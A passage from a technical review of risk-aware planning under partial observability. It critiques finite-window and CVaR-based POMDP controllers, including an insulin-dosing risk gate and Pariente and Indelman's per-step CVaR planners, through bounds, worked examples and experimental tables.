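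Real critics usually share much of their training data, so their errors are more alike and the effect should be weaker. Their disagreement is then also a poorer guide to how wrong they might be. Liu and colleagues prove that the correct value probably lies between the highest and lowest critics' estimates, but the proof assumes independent errors. With five critics, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all five are wrong in the same direction is 1 in 16 if their errors are independent, but can be close to 1 if their errors are strongly correlated.

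### When a window of history can replace the belief

A belief summarises everything the controller has seen, while a 24-minute window covers only the last 24 minutes. How much this matters depends on how quickly old information stops being useful. Suppose two observers start with different beliefs, then see the same actions and observations and both apply the usual update. If their beliefs converge, a controller can safely drop whatever information made them differ at the start. Control theorists call this convergence filter stability.

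Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, turn this idea into a planning method. At each step, their controller pretends that its belief at the start of the window was some fixed guess, applies the updates for the actions and observations inside the window, and treats the result as its belief. There are only finitely many possible windows, so the planner has a finite problem to solve. The loss depends on how far these restarted beliefs are, on average, from the true ones. For a window of $N$ steps, they prove that it is at most a constant times $\kappa^N$, where

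$$\kappa = \left(1 - \delta(T)\right)\left(2 - \delta(O)\right)$$

has to be less than 1. Here $\delta(T)$ is the Dobrushin coefficient of the transition model. To compute it, take two starting states and the same action, add up the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible next state, and find the lowest total over all pairs of states and all actions. A coefficient of 1 means that the present state makes no difference to the next one, and 0 means that some pair of states has no successor in common. The coefficient $\delta(O)$ is the same quantity for the observation model.

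In the earlier meal example, a meal continues with probability 0.9 and starts with probability 0.1, so $\delta(T) = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The sensor shows a rise with probability 0.8 during a meal and 0.1 otherwise, so $\delta(O) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. This gives $\kappa = 0.8 \times 1.7 = 1.36$, so the guarantee does not apply. Old information can still fade quickly. If two observers initially assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to a meal and then see three rises in a row, the gap between their beliefs shrinks from 0.8 to 0.34, then 0.06, then 0.007. Kara and Yüksel stress that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and report that the error also goes to zero in examples that violate it.

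Their theorems also restrict the discount factor. One requires it to be below $1/(4s + 1)$, or 0.2 when $s = 1$, where $s$ measures how strongly the distribution of the next belief depends on the present one. Another version, which needs the restarted beliefs to be close to the true ones for every possible window, allows discount factors up to about 0.52 in the meal example. At 0.52, with three-minute steps, a cost one hour ahead would count for about two millionths of its value. These theorems explain why windows can work, but they do not cover an insulin controller that must account for the next few hours.

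Forgetting happens when the state changes so randomly that its past stops mattering, or when the observations are informative enough to override the controller's earlier belief. Neither happens while the vehicle waits at the bridge, because the bridge does not change and waiting reveals nothing about it. Suppose the vehicle inspects the bridge, finds it sound, and then has to wait eight steps for traffic. If the controller uses a window of eight observations, the window now contains only observations from the wait. If the controller restarts from the original belief of 0.1, it will inspect the bridge again and take another 2 per cent risk of failure, when it should cross. A longer window fails in the same way if the wait is long enough.

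Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, study what happens when the controller also has to learn its model from data. They assume that every transition has a probability of at least $p$ and every observation a probability of at least $q$, whatever the state. With $S$ states, rewards between −1 and 1, and a window of $m$ observations, the window then costs at most

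$$\frac{4\,(1 - Spq)^{m-1}}{(1 - \gamma)^2}$$

in long-run reward. They test their method on a small problem called Probe, in which a hidden two-valued state keeps its value with probability 0.95 at each step. The controller can pay for a probe by giving up a step's reward, and the probe reveals the state with probability 0.95. For short windows, the best policy is to probe once, act on the result for as long as the window lasts, and then probe again.

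In their experiments with windows of one to five observations, the best achievable value rose with window length, and the learned policies approached it once they had enough data. The guarantee is far more pessimistic than these results. In Probe, $Spq = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.025 = 0.0025$, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the bound falls below 0.1 only for windows of more than 3,300 observations. The amount of data needed for the guarantee also grows exponentially with window length. With three actions, each extra step multiplies the main factor in that amount by $(3/0.025)^2$, or 14,400.

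Jordan and Kamgarpour describe windows as a special case of the approximate information state, a concept that Jayakumar Subramanian, Aditya Mahajan and colleagues developed in a 2022 paper. An approximate information state is any summary of the history that predicts two things well enough: the expected immediate reward, and its own next value. If the errors in these predictions are at most $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_s$, a policy that is optimal for the summary loses at most

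$$\frac{2\left(\varepsilon_r + \gamma B\, \varepsilon_s\right)}{1 - \gamma}$$

compared with the best policy based on the full history, where $B$ measures how strongly the value depends on the summary. The summary does not have to be a window. At the bridge, a note reading "not inspected", "sound" or "unsound" satisfies both requirements exactly, however long the traffic lasts. Insulin on board plays a similar part in the glucose controller.

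Without the second requirement, a summary may predict the next violation perfectly and still be a poor basis for planning, because it does not determine what the controller will know later. Liu and colleagues argue that their proxy state is Markovian, meaning that it contains everything needed to predict its own next value, because the predicted risk is a function of the window. This shows only that adding the risk to the window loses nothing. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) notes that a window treated as a state is generally not Markovian. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) shows that Q-learning, a standard way to train a critic, still converges on windows and gives near-optimal policies if the filter is stable enough.

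All these guarantees concern expected discounted cost. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for worst-case cost, but leaves open how approximation quality trades off against computation. A planner that minimises static CVaR would also have to summarise its accumulated cost, which may not be possible to infer from a window of recent readings.

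Liu and colleagues describe the method as an approximation for problems where near-term danger dominates the decision, not as a complete replacement for reasoning with a POMDP. They write that their appendix does not prove that the proxy state and predicted risk are sufficient for optimal control, and that a single risk number cannot in general contain all the information in a belief.

### The error bound

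The paper also contains a bound on the error in the critics' target. It compares two value functions. The exact one, $Q^*$, uses the full history and the true risk and allows only actions whose risk is at most $\tau$. The proxy version, $\tilde Q$, uses the window and the learned risk, and also charges $\lambda(\hat\rho - \tau)$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is a price on risk. In the notation used here, with discount factor $\gamma$ and window length $W$, the bound is

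$$\|Q^* - \tilde Q\|_\infty \le \frac{L C \kappa^W}{(1 - \gamma)^2} + \frac{|\lambda - \lambda^*|}{1 - \gamma} + \frac{\lambda^*}{1 - \gamma}\, O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The first term is the loss from dropping old history. It holds if the belief based on the window differs from the full-history belief by at most $C\kappa^W$, and $L$ measures how sensitive rewards and readings are to the state. The second term comes from using a penalty weight other than the ideal one, $\lambda^*$. The third comes from learning the risk from $n$ labelled examples.

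The first term can be large even when forgetting is fast. Take a discount factor of 0.99 and suppose that the influence of old history halves at every step. A window of eight steps then gives

$$\frac{0.5^8}{0.01^2} \approx 39,$$

which still has to be multiplied by $LC$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no value can exceed 100 in size, so an error of this order would make the guarantee nearly useless. It takes a window of 17 steps, or 51 minutes, to bring the factor below 0.1. And halving every three minutes is very optimistic for insulin, which acts for hours. If 90 per cent of the influence survived each step, the window would have to cover 110 steps, or five and a half hours.

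In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, small changes in window length barely affected performance, probably because the insulin-on-board feature already reflects older doses. If so, the bound is too pessimistic about the controller because it accounts for only the raw window.

The second term has a more basic problem. The equation that defines $Q^*$ has no risk penalty, but the proof compares the proxy's penalty with one of $\lambda^*(\rho - \tau)$, where $\rho$ is the true risk. All three terms can therefore be zero while the two value functions still differ. For example, suppose the penalty weight has its ideal value of 2, the tolerance $\tau$ is 0.25, and the window and the risk estimates are perfect. An action with a risk of 0.05 then earns a bonus of 0.4 in the proxy problem and none in the exact one. When all three terms are zero, the bound as written holds only if $\lambda^*$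 is zero or every action has a risk of exactly $\tau$.

The third term depends on an assumption that already contains much of the conclusion. Liu and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the risk estimated from the window converges to the true risk given the full history. An estimator that uses only the window cannot do this unless the window is sufficient. Suppose the summary leaves out insulin on board, as the theory does, and two equally common histories end in the same window. One patient took a large dose 40 minutes ago and has a 0.45 risk of a low, while the other did not and has a risk of 0.05. The estimate converges to 0.25 for both, an error of 0.20 that more data will not reduce. With a tolerance of 0.25, the dose passes in both cases.

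Two further results depend on the same assumption. First, if the unrestricted choice is clearly too risky, the gate will probably replace it with an action whose true risk is at most slightly above $\tau$. In the example just given, the gate would approve a dose with a risk of 0.45. Second, the gated policy makes the same choice as what the paper calls the POMDP policy if that choice has an estimated risk comfortably below the limit.

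The theorem's "POMDP policy" chooses the action that maximises the proxy value when there is no safety limit, and it uses the same window as the gated policy. The theorem therefore shows only that removing other options does not change which option is best. It does not guarantee agreement with belief-space planning. At the bridge, both policies could choose the unnecessary second inspection after the traffic clears, while the belief-space optimum is to cross.

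### Results on simulated patients

Liu and colleagues tested the controller for 14 days on ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, each of whom ate four meals a day at roughly fixed times. They compared it with several others, including PID, PPO, Safe-PPO and a planner labelled "POMDP". PID is a classic feedback rule that sets the dose from the current glucose error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Safe-PPO adds safety measures to it. The table gives percentages of time, with standard deviations.

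| Controller | Adults, 70–180 mg/dL | Adults, below 70 | Adolescents, 70–180 mg/dL | Adolescents, below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gate | 82.0 ± 12.0 | 4.2 ± 7.2 | 71.6 ± 16.5 | 11.2 ± 11.1 |
| PID | 80.4 ± 18.8 | 9.7 ± 13.3 | 66.6 ± 21.0 | 20.3 ± 15.4 |
| PPO | 77.3 ± 16.9 | 2.2 ± 4.5 | 65.7 ± 17.1 | 13.8 ± 14.4 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 ± 18.5 | 1.9 ± 3.9 | 66.3 ± 17.4 | 13.3 ± 14.2 |
| "POMDP" | 74.4 ± 16.5 | 11.6 ± 12.2 | 56.9 ± 8.6 | 10.0 ± 8.0 |

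The risk gate had the highest average time in range in both groups but was not the safest controller in either. Adults spent about an hour a day below 70 mg/dL under the risk gate, about half an hour under PPO, and slightly less than that under Safe-PPO. Adolescents had slightly less low glucose under the "POMDP" planner than under the risk gate, but their glucose was too high for a third of the time. Clinicians usually aim for less than 4 per cent of time below 70 mg/dL, and 11.2 per cent is more than two and a half hours a day.

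The standard deviations are also large compared with the differences between controllers. In adults, the risk gate leads PID by 1.6 percentage points, while the standard deviations are 12.0 and 18.8. Most of that variation presumably comes from differences between patients. Since every controller treated the same virtual patients, a patient-by-patient comparison could show a consistent advantage that the averages alone do not establish. The 5.0-point lead in adolescents is more promising but has the same problem.

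The paper also ranks the controllers by averaging their ranks on time in range, time below 70 and time above 180. The risk gate comes first in both groups. This score gives high and low glucose equal weight, although a severe low is far more dangerous in the short run. For adults, PID ranks second, ahead of PPO, even though it produced more than four times as much low glucose.

The saving in computation is clearer. The risk gate took between a ninth and a tenth of the "POMDP" planner's time on the same laptop, though it was slower than PID and PPO.

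Liu and colleagues do not describe the "POMDP" planner's model, its solver or how far ahead it plans. In adults, glucose was in range for less time under this planner than under PID, and below 70 for more time. PID doses depend only on past readings, so an exact belief-space planner with the right model could imitate PID and could not do worse by its own objective. The "POMDP" planner must therefore have had a poor model, a poor solution or an objective that differs from time in range. Its results show that the risk gate beat one planner, but they are little evidence of how close the gate comes to the belief-space optimum.

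Liu and colleagues also compared the predicted risk with a "realised" risk, computed afterwards by putting the actual next reading into the controller's own formula in place of the forecast. The two had a correlation of 0.998 and fell on the same side of the threshold in 98 per cent of steps. Because both use the same formula, the comparison measures how well the predictor forecasts glucose one step ahead, which is fairly easy because glucose changes little in three minutes. It does not test whether a predicted risk of 0.20 is followed by a violation a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not compare the predictor with an independent clinical label.

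In the same test, the predicted risk was above the threshold in 47.6 per cent of steps. An actual next reading exists only for the dose the patient received, so these must be the predicted risks of the doses the controller chose. If so, no dose had a predicted risk below the threshold in nearly half of the steps, and the controller used its fallback. The mixed value would then have determined the dose only in the remaining steps.

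The paper does not report results without the hard shields, so it is difficult to tell how much of the safety comes from the gate. It does vary the window, the threshold, the number of critics and the risk penalty. Loosening the threshold substantially increased time below 70, so the hard limit on predicted risk seems to matter. Adding critics beyond a small ensemble made little difference.

### Results on robot navigation

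The second set of experiments used two tasks from Safety-Gym, in which simulated robots earn reward for moving well and incur cost for unsafe behaviour. In the Goal task, a robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards. In the Circle task, it earns reward for circling quickly but must stay within boundaries. Several of the competing methods, including CPO and PCPO, are reinforcement-learning algorithms designed to keep the expected cost below a limit.

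| Method | Goal, reward | Goal, cost | Circle, reward | Circle, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gate | 5.39 ± 2.35 | 36.9 ± 10.3 | 10.86 ± 6.75 | 106.5 ± 51.2 |
| PPO | 11.37 ± 1.39 | 109.9 ± 43.9 | 25.15 ± 9.46 | 278.5 ± 32.1 |
| CPO | −0.12 ± 0.46 | 25.7 ± 36.3 | 4.23 ± 1.87 | 61.3 ± 29.0 |
| PCPO | −0.73 ± 1.19 | 5.7 ± 8.0 | 3.13 ± 1.63 | 51.7 ± 24.4 |
| "POMDP" | −0.71 ± 1.95 | 101.5 ± 26.3 | 9.53 ± 2.46 | 237.2 ± 31.3 |

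On Goal, the risk gate cut PPO's cost by about two-thirds and kept nearly half of its reward, while the methods with lower costs earned almost no reward. On Circle, five methods had lower average costs than the risk gate and still earned some reward. One of them, FOCOPS, earned a reward of 7.33 at a cost of 94.1, and its results overlap heavily with those of the risk gate.

The controller still does not meet the benchmark's own safety standard. The paper's normalised costs imply a limit of 25, and the risk gate's cost was about 1.5 times that limit on Goal and 4.3 times on Circle. PCPO met the limit on Goal, but no method met it on Circle.

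Liu and colleagues base their main claim on the ratio of reward to cost, which is highest for the risk gate on both tasks. On Circle, the risk gate's lead over unconstrained PPO is narrow, 0.102 against 0.090. The ratio doesn't take the cost limit into account, and when rewards are negative, a higher cost improves it. On Goal, PCPO and the "POMDP" planner earned almost the same negative reward, and PCPO's ratio was worse, −0.129 against −0.007, even though the planner's cost was 18 times as high.

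The comparison also used only three random seeds, and some methods have standard deviations larger than their means. Two of the competing algorithms, TRPO-Lag and RCPO, have identical means and standard deviations on both tasks, which suggests a copying error or a shared implementation.

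## Tail risk within the current belief

The risk gate predicts danger from recent readings instead of a belief. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) keeps the belief and changes how the planner calculates the cost of each step. An ordinary planner averages an action's cost over all the states the system might be in, whereas this one averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those states. It then adds up the costs along each possible future in the usual way. The risk measure applies to one step at a time, but the planner still accounts for the costs of later steps.

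### Changing only the cost of a step

Pariente and Indelman replace the expected cost of a step, $E_{x \sim b}[c(x,a)]$, with the CVaR of the same cost over the belief,

$$c_\alpha(b,a) = \underset{x \sim b}{\text{CVaR}_\alpha}\left[c(x,a)\right],$$

and leave the rest of the planner's recursion alone:

$$V(b) = \min_a \left\{ c_\alpha(b,a) + \gamma\, E\left[V(b')\right] \right\}.$$

If an action costs $L$ in dangerous states and nothing in safe ones, and the belief assigns probability $p$ to danger, then the expected cost is $pL$ and the per-step CVaR is the smaller of $pL/\alpha$ and $L$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR is ten times the expected cost until $p$ reaches 0.1, and then it stops rising. Crossing the bridge therefore has a CVaR of 100 whether the probability that it is unsound is 0.1 or 0.9. If the vehicle had to cross one of two bridges with these probabilities, the planner would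 be indifferent between them, although one is nine times as likely to fail.

Because the total is still an expected sum, the plans are time-consistent, and the planner does not have to record past costs as a static CVaR planner must. An existing tree-search planner needs only a new cost function if it keeps a set of particles at each node, since it can compute the tail from them.

Iterated CVaR requires more work. In their January paper, Pariente and Indelman had to replace the usual rule for choosing which actions to explore, because it relies on a statistical bound that holds for averages but not for tails. They also dropped the quick random simulations that standard planners use to estimate distant costs, because a planner can update a mean one sample at a time but not a CVaR estimate.

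### Three places to apply CVaR

| Version | Value of a plan | What the tail covers |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\right]$ | The total cost of the run |
| Iterated CVaR | $E_x[c(x,a)] + \gamma\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[V(b')]$ | What the next observation will reveal |
| Per-step CVaR | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha[c(x,a)] + \gamma\,E[V(b')]$ | Which state the system is in now |

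Iterated CVaR averages over all present states but only over the worst cases for the next belief. Per-step CVaR does the reverse. As a result, both depend on when the planner counts a failure.

Suppose the planner assigns the cost of 100 for a failed crossing to the same step as the crossing, before the vehicle observes the outcome. Iterated CVaR then uses the expected cost, 10, and per-step CVaR uses the tail cost, 100. If the planner assigns the cost one step later, after the vehicle has observed the failure, the failure becomes one of the possible next beliefs. Iterated CVaR then gives 100 and per-step CVaR gives 10. The table shows the values for each first action at $\alpha = 0.1$, with the chance failures of the inspection and the detour treated as part of the hidden state.

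| First action | Static | Iterated, charged at once | Iterated, charged later | Per-step, charged at once | Per-step, charged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Inspect | 29.9 | 12.8 | 58 | 26.4 | 4.88 |
| Detour | 45 | 9 | 45 | 45 | 9 |

Iterated CVaR selects the detour under both conventions because it gives heavy weight to the possibility of an unfavorable inspection result. Per-step CVaR and static CVaR both select the inspection under either convention. When the cost is charged later, the per-step values equal the expected costs from the original problem, so per-step CVaR is no longer risk-averse, even though nothing that happens to the vehicle has changed. Static CVaR has the same value under both conventions because it depends only on the total cost.

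When the charge is immediate, per-step CVaR makes the vehicle somewhat more cautious. It inspects when the probability that the bridge is unsound is between about 0.023 and 0.52, compared with between 0.044 and 0.567 under expected cost.

### When the per-step measure misjudges a whole run

Suppose each step of a ten-step run costs 10 with probability 0.1, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting. The controller cannot affect these costs. The expected total cost is 10, but the tail of the total depends on how the costs at different steps are related and on what the controller learns.

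| Source of the danger | Summed per-step CVaR | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed state that the controller never observes | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| A new, independent draw at every step | 100 | 28.5 | 10 |
| One fixed state that the controller learns after the first step | 19 | 100 | 91 |

In the first case, the state is dangerous with probability 0.1, and a dangerous state incurs a cost of 10 at every step. The controller learns nothing, so its belief stays at 0.1 and it estimates the risk as 10 at each step, or 100 over the ten steps. The total cost is 100 in the worst tenth of runs, so static CVaR is also 100.

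With independent draws, the controller still assigns a tail cost of 10 to every step, for a total of 100, but a run in which all ten steps are costly is now extremely unlikely. The worst tenth of runs consists of those with three or more costly steps, which have a total probability of 0.070, and enough runs with two costly steps to supply the rest. Their average cost is 28.5, so the per-step measure overstates the tail by a factor of about 3.5.

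In the third case, the controller assigns a cost of 10 to the first step and then learns the state. With probability 0.9 the state is safe and the other nine steps cost nothing; otherwise they cost 90 in total. The per-step measure averages over these two beliefs, which gives $10 + 0.1 \times 90 = 19$. The realised costs are the same as in the first case, so static CVaR is still 100, more than five times the per-step value.

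Two inequalities explain the pattern. Let $C_k$ be the cost at step $k$ and $h_k$ the history before it. For any fixed policy,

$$\sum_k E\left[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C_k \mid h_k)\right] \le \sum_k \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C_k), \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\sum_k C_k\Big) \le \sum_k \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C_k).$$

The left side of the first inequality is the summed per-step CVaR. Pariente and Indelman prove this inequality in an appendix. The second inequality states that CVaR is subadditive. Pariente and Indelman (2026) favour CVaR partly for this property in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*. The right side is the same in both inequalities and equals 100 in all three cases.

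The per-step measure falls below this ceiling when observations reveal the danger before the cost occurs. Static CVaR falls below it when the costs of different steps occur in different runs. Any error in the per-step measure therefore overstates the tail if the controller learns nothing useful, and understates it if the costs always occur together.

Pariente and Indelman warn that their measure may underestimate the risk of a run when costs are strongly correlated over time. In the first case, the costs are perfectly correlated and the two measures agree, so correlation alone does not cause the underestimate. It occurs only if the controller also learns about the danger during the run, as most controllers with useful sensors do.

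The per-step measure also assigns value to information that the controller cannot use. Adding a gauge that reveals the state after the first step turns the first case into the third and lowers the planner's value from 100 to 19. The planner would therefore accept up to 81 in added cost for the gauge, although its reading changes nothing and the run's expected cost is only 10. A planner that minimised expected cost or static CVaR would accept no added cost. In real tasks a controller can usually act on what it learns, so some of this extra value placed on information may be useful, but the designer has not chosen its size.

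### How much sampling each measure needs

The planner makes two approximations. It samples a limited number of future beliefs, and it represents each belief with a limited number of particles.

For the first approximation, Pariente and Indelman again analyse a full search over $N_b$ sampled successor beliefs per action, known as sparse sampling. With $n$ steps remaining, step costs that vary by at most $\Delta$, and a logarithmic factor $K$ that depends on the size of the tree and the required confidence, the error in the value is at most

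$$\Delta \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2} \sqrt{\frac{K}{2N_b}}.$$

The risk level does not appear in the error bound because the planner computes the present step's CVaR exactly from its particles. This term cancels when the proof compares the true value with the estimate, leaving only the ordinary error from averaging over sampled futures.

In iterated CVaR, the tail is taken over the sampled futures themselves. If the errors fall on the worst tenth of successors, averaging over that tenth magnifies them tenfold, and the same can happen at every earlier step. In the January paper, the bound on how far an estimate can fall below the true value is

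$$\gamma \Delta \left( \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{n-k}{\alpha^k} \right) \sqrt{\frac{5K'}{\alpha N_b}},$$

where $K'$ is a similar logarithmic factor. With five steps remaining and $\alpha = 0.1$, the sum is $5 + 40 + 300 + 2{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 12{,}345$. The corresponding factor for per-step CVaR is 15. The iterated bound also has an extra $1/\alpha$ under the square root. If the logarithmic factors are equal and there is no discounting, iterated CVaR needs nearly 70 million times as many samples per action for the same guarantee.

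This comparison is between worst-case bounds, and even the better bound is far from practical. With four actions, five steps remaining and 95 per cent confidence, keeping the per-step error below a tenth of $\Delta$ requires about 730,000 successor beliefs for each action at every node. The experiments instead use tree-search planners that concentrate on promising actions, and Pariente and Indelman leave the analysis of these planners to future work.

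The risk level also affects the accuracy of the second approximation, because CVaR depends on the shape of the cost distribution's tail, and only a fraction $\alpha$ of the particles describe that tail. With 200 equally weighted particles, the worst tenth contains 20 and the worst hundredth contains two. A dangerous state with probability 0.005 is missing from 200 independent particles about 37 per cent of the time, and the planner's risk estimate then leaves it out.

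The paper's bound on this error is

$$\frac{\Delta\, d}{\alpha} \left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^n\right) \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_p}$ for $N_p$ particles. The factor $1/\alpha$ multiplies the whole sum once and does not grow with the number of steps. The number $d$ limits how much more probable any state can be under the true belief than under the distribution from which the particles come. The analysis draws particles without regard to the observations and reweights them afterwards, so $d$ can grow quickly. If each observation doubles the relative weight of the true state, $d$ is at least 32 after five steps.

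The bound applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, with five steps remaining and 95 per cent confidence, meeting this condition requires about 7,400 particles even in the best case, $d = 1$, but the experiments use 200. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge this gap and regard the requirement as conservative. In a separate test on two tasks, their planner kept its advantage over the ordinary planner with 50 to 500 particles.

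A designer who cares about static CVaR can still estimate it for a given policy by simulating many runs. Pariente and Indelman's paper on static CVaR shows what the result is worth when the simulations use a cheaper, approximate model. Suppose the cumulative distributions of total cost under the two models differ by at most $\varepsilon < \alpha$, and no run costs more than $M$. The true static CVaR is then at most

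$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha} M + \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) \text{CVaR}_{\alpha - \varepsilon}(\text{cheap model}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the true CVaR is at most 44 when the simplified model gives 30. But $\varepsilon$ accumulates over the run. If the simplified model's belief transitions are off by 0.01 at each of ten steps, $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.1 and the bound on the true CVaR rises to $M$.

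### Results on four tasks

In the January paper, Pariente and Indelman modified two tree-search planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, to minimise iterated CVaR. PFT-DPW simulates whole particle beliefs, while POMCPOW simulates individual states and assembles beliefs from them. Over 200 episodes each of a pursuit task and a navigation task, the modified planners reduced iterated CVaR by 17 to 51 per cent.

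This comparison uses the modified planners' own objective, and the paper does not count accidents. The score is also a rough estimate, computed by looking three steps ahead and sampling five successor beliefs at each step. With five samples, the worst tenth is the single worst sample, and a one-in-ten outcome is missing from all five 59 per cent of the time.

The experiments with per-step CVaR are broader. They compare the ordinary, iterated and per-step versions of both planners on four tasks, with 500 episodes per configuration, $\alpha = 0.1$ and four seconds of planning per step:

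- In LightDark, a robot moves to a goal past obstacles. An obstacle costs 400 with probability 0.1.
- In the pushing task, a robot pushes an object to a goal near an obstacle. A collision costs 50 with probability 0.1.
- In LaserTag, a robot chases an opponent across an area with two danger zones. In a zone, it gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is zero.
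- In PacMan, the player avoids two ghosts. A collision costs 100 with probability 0.2.

The table gives the average number of danger encounters per episode. For LaserTag, these are steps spent in a danger zone.

| Task | Base planner | Ordinary | Iterated CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | PFT-DPW | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| LightDark | POMCPOW | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing | PFT-DPW | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 |
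| Pushing | POMCPOW | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| LaserTag | PFT-DPW | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| LaserTag | POMCPOW | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| PacMan | PFT-DPW | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| PacMan | POMCPOW | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Per-step CVaR reduced danger encounters relative to the ordinary planner in all eight comparisons. It also beat iterated CVaR in six of them; the exceptions were POMCPOW on LightDark and LaserTag. Iterated CVaR was much less consistent, and it increased collisions with PFT-DPW on the pushing task.

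All planners reached the goal in every episode of LightDark and LaserTag, and PacMan has no goal. On the pushing task, per-step CVaR made the robot safer mainly by making it give up:

| Goal rate on the pushing task | Ordinary | Iterated CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFT-DPW | 68% | 59% | 27% |
| POMCPOW | 64% | 71% | 33% |

The ordinary version of POMCPOW had about 4.4 collisions for every goal it reached, the per-step version 5.0 and the iterated version 3.1. Pariente and Indelman attribute the low goal rate to the choice of $\alpha$, since the object has to pass close to the obstacle, and suggest that a larger $\alpha$ would recover some of the lost goals. That is plausible, but at the same $\alpha$, iterated CVaR with POMCPOW cut collisions by about a fifth without lowering the goal rate.

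The LaserTag result is the most dramatic, but it has little to do with uncertainty about the state. If $c(x,a)$ were the average cost in each state, as in the theory, it would be zero inside a danger zone, and CVaR over the belief would give the robot no reason to stay out. The planner must therefore draw a random cost for each particle. The tail then includes chance outcomes as well as hidden states, and the planner would still assign a cost of 90 to a step in the zone even if the robot knew exactly where it was. Random costs also violate the sampling guarantee's assumption that the particles determine the cost of a step.

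A simpler method could probably have achieved much of the improvement. On LightDark and the pushing task, the chance of a penalty in one step never exceeds 0.1, because even a robot certain to be in the obstacle is penalized only one time in ten. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR therefore multiplies the expected penalty by ten, apart from smaller costs that vary across the belief. An ordinary planner with penalties of 4,000 and 500 would have nearly the same objective, as would one in LaserTag with a flat penalty of 90 for each step in a danger zone. Pariente and Indelman do not test this baseline, so the experiments show that larger penalties for danger make a planner more careful, but not that the planner needs a tail measure.

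The ordinary planners were also weak baselines on LightDark. Ordinary POMCPOW is meant to minimise expected cost, yet its average discounted return was −104.1, far below the per-step version's −23.3. A limited search can easily miss a penalty that occurs one time in ten, and CVaR gives that penalty much more weight. Part of the gain on this task therefore comes from better search rather than greater aversion to risk.

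The tuning may have contributed. Pariente and Indelman used ten episodes per trial to tune every planner to minimise the sum of per-step CVaRs. This favours the new method, which is the only one that optimises that sum directly, although they present the comparison as fair. The tuning also led ordinary POMCPOW to search 15, 10, 11 and 7 steps ahead on the four tasks, while the per-step version searched 2, 2, 3 and 6. Across both base planners, half of the per-step configurations searched only two steps ahead, so they had a short planning horizon as well as a local risk measure.

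Another weakness of the main score is that each planner computes it from its own particle belief. If a planner has lost track of the robot and has no particles near an obstacle, the step counts as safe. The encounter counts should not have this problem if they record what really happened, and they mostly agree with the score. In an appendix, Pariente and Indelman derive bounds on the true value using only the realised costs. But with 500 episodes of LightDark and 95 per cent confidence, the sampling margin on the upper bound is more than 6,000, while the reported scores range from 59 to 820.

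The paper claims that the per-step planners had the best static CVaR on every task, but its extended results do not support this. The table gives the lowest static CVaR, expressed as a cost, for each kind of planner.

| Task | Ordinary | Iterated CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 451.9 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| Pushing | 44.9 | 33.1 | 22.4 |
| LaserTag | 67.3 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| PacMan | 43.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |

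An iterated planner leads on LightDark, PacMan and LaserTag, though only by 0.1 on LaserTag. The per-step planners lead only on the pushing task, where they usually failed to reach the goal. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and each figure rests on only 50 episodes, the worst tenth of 500, so the small differences on LaserTag and PacMan may well be noise.

These static CVaRs also leave out some of the risk that the method is meant to address. Pariente and Indelman average the cost over the belief at each step, add up these averages, and take the CVaR of the total across episodes. Their paper on static CVaR defines the total in the same way. In the ten-step example with a fixed danger that the controller never observes, the average cost is 1 at every step of every run. The total is therefore always 10, and so is its CVaR, whereas the CVaR of the realised costs is 100. The realised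 costs are available in simulation, so Pariente and Indelman could have computed static CVaR from them instead.

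## Averaging fully observed values over the belief, and aircraft collision avoidance

Simulating future beliefs, as the CVaR planners do, takes a lot of computation. Using the belief only for the present decision takes much less. This method solves the problem in advance as if the state were visible, then averages the resulting action values over the current belief. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) called it QMDP in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. Q is the usual symbol for an action's value, and an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP whose state is visible.

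The first stage computes a table with one entry for each state and action:

$$Q(x,a) = c(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(x',a').$$

The second stage takes place while the system is running. The controller updates its belief after each observation and chooses the action with the lowest average,

$$\sum_x b(x)\, Q(x,a).$$

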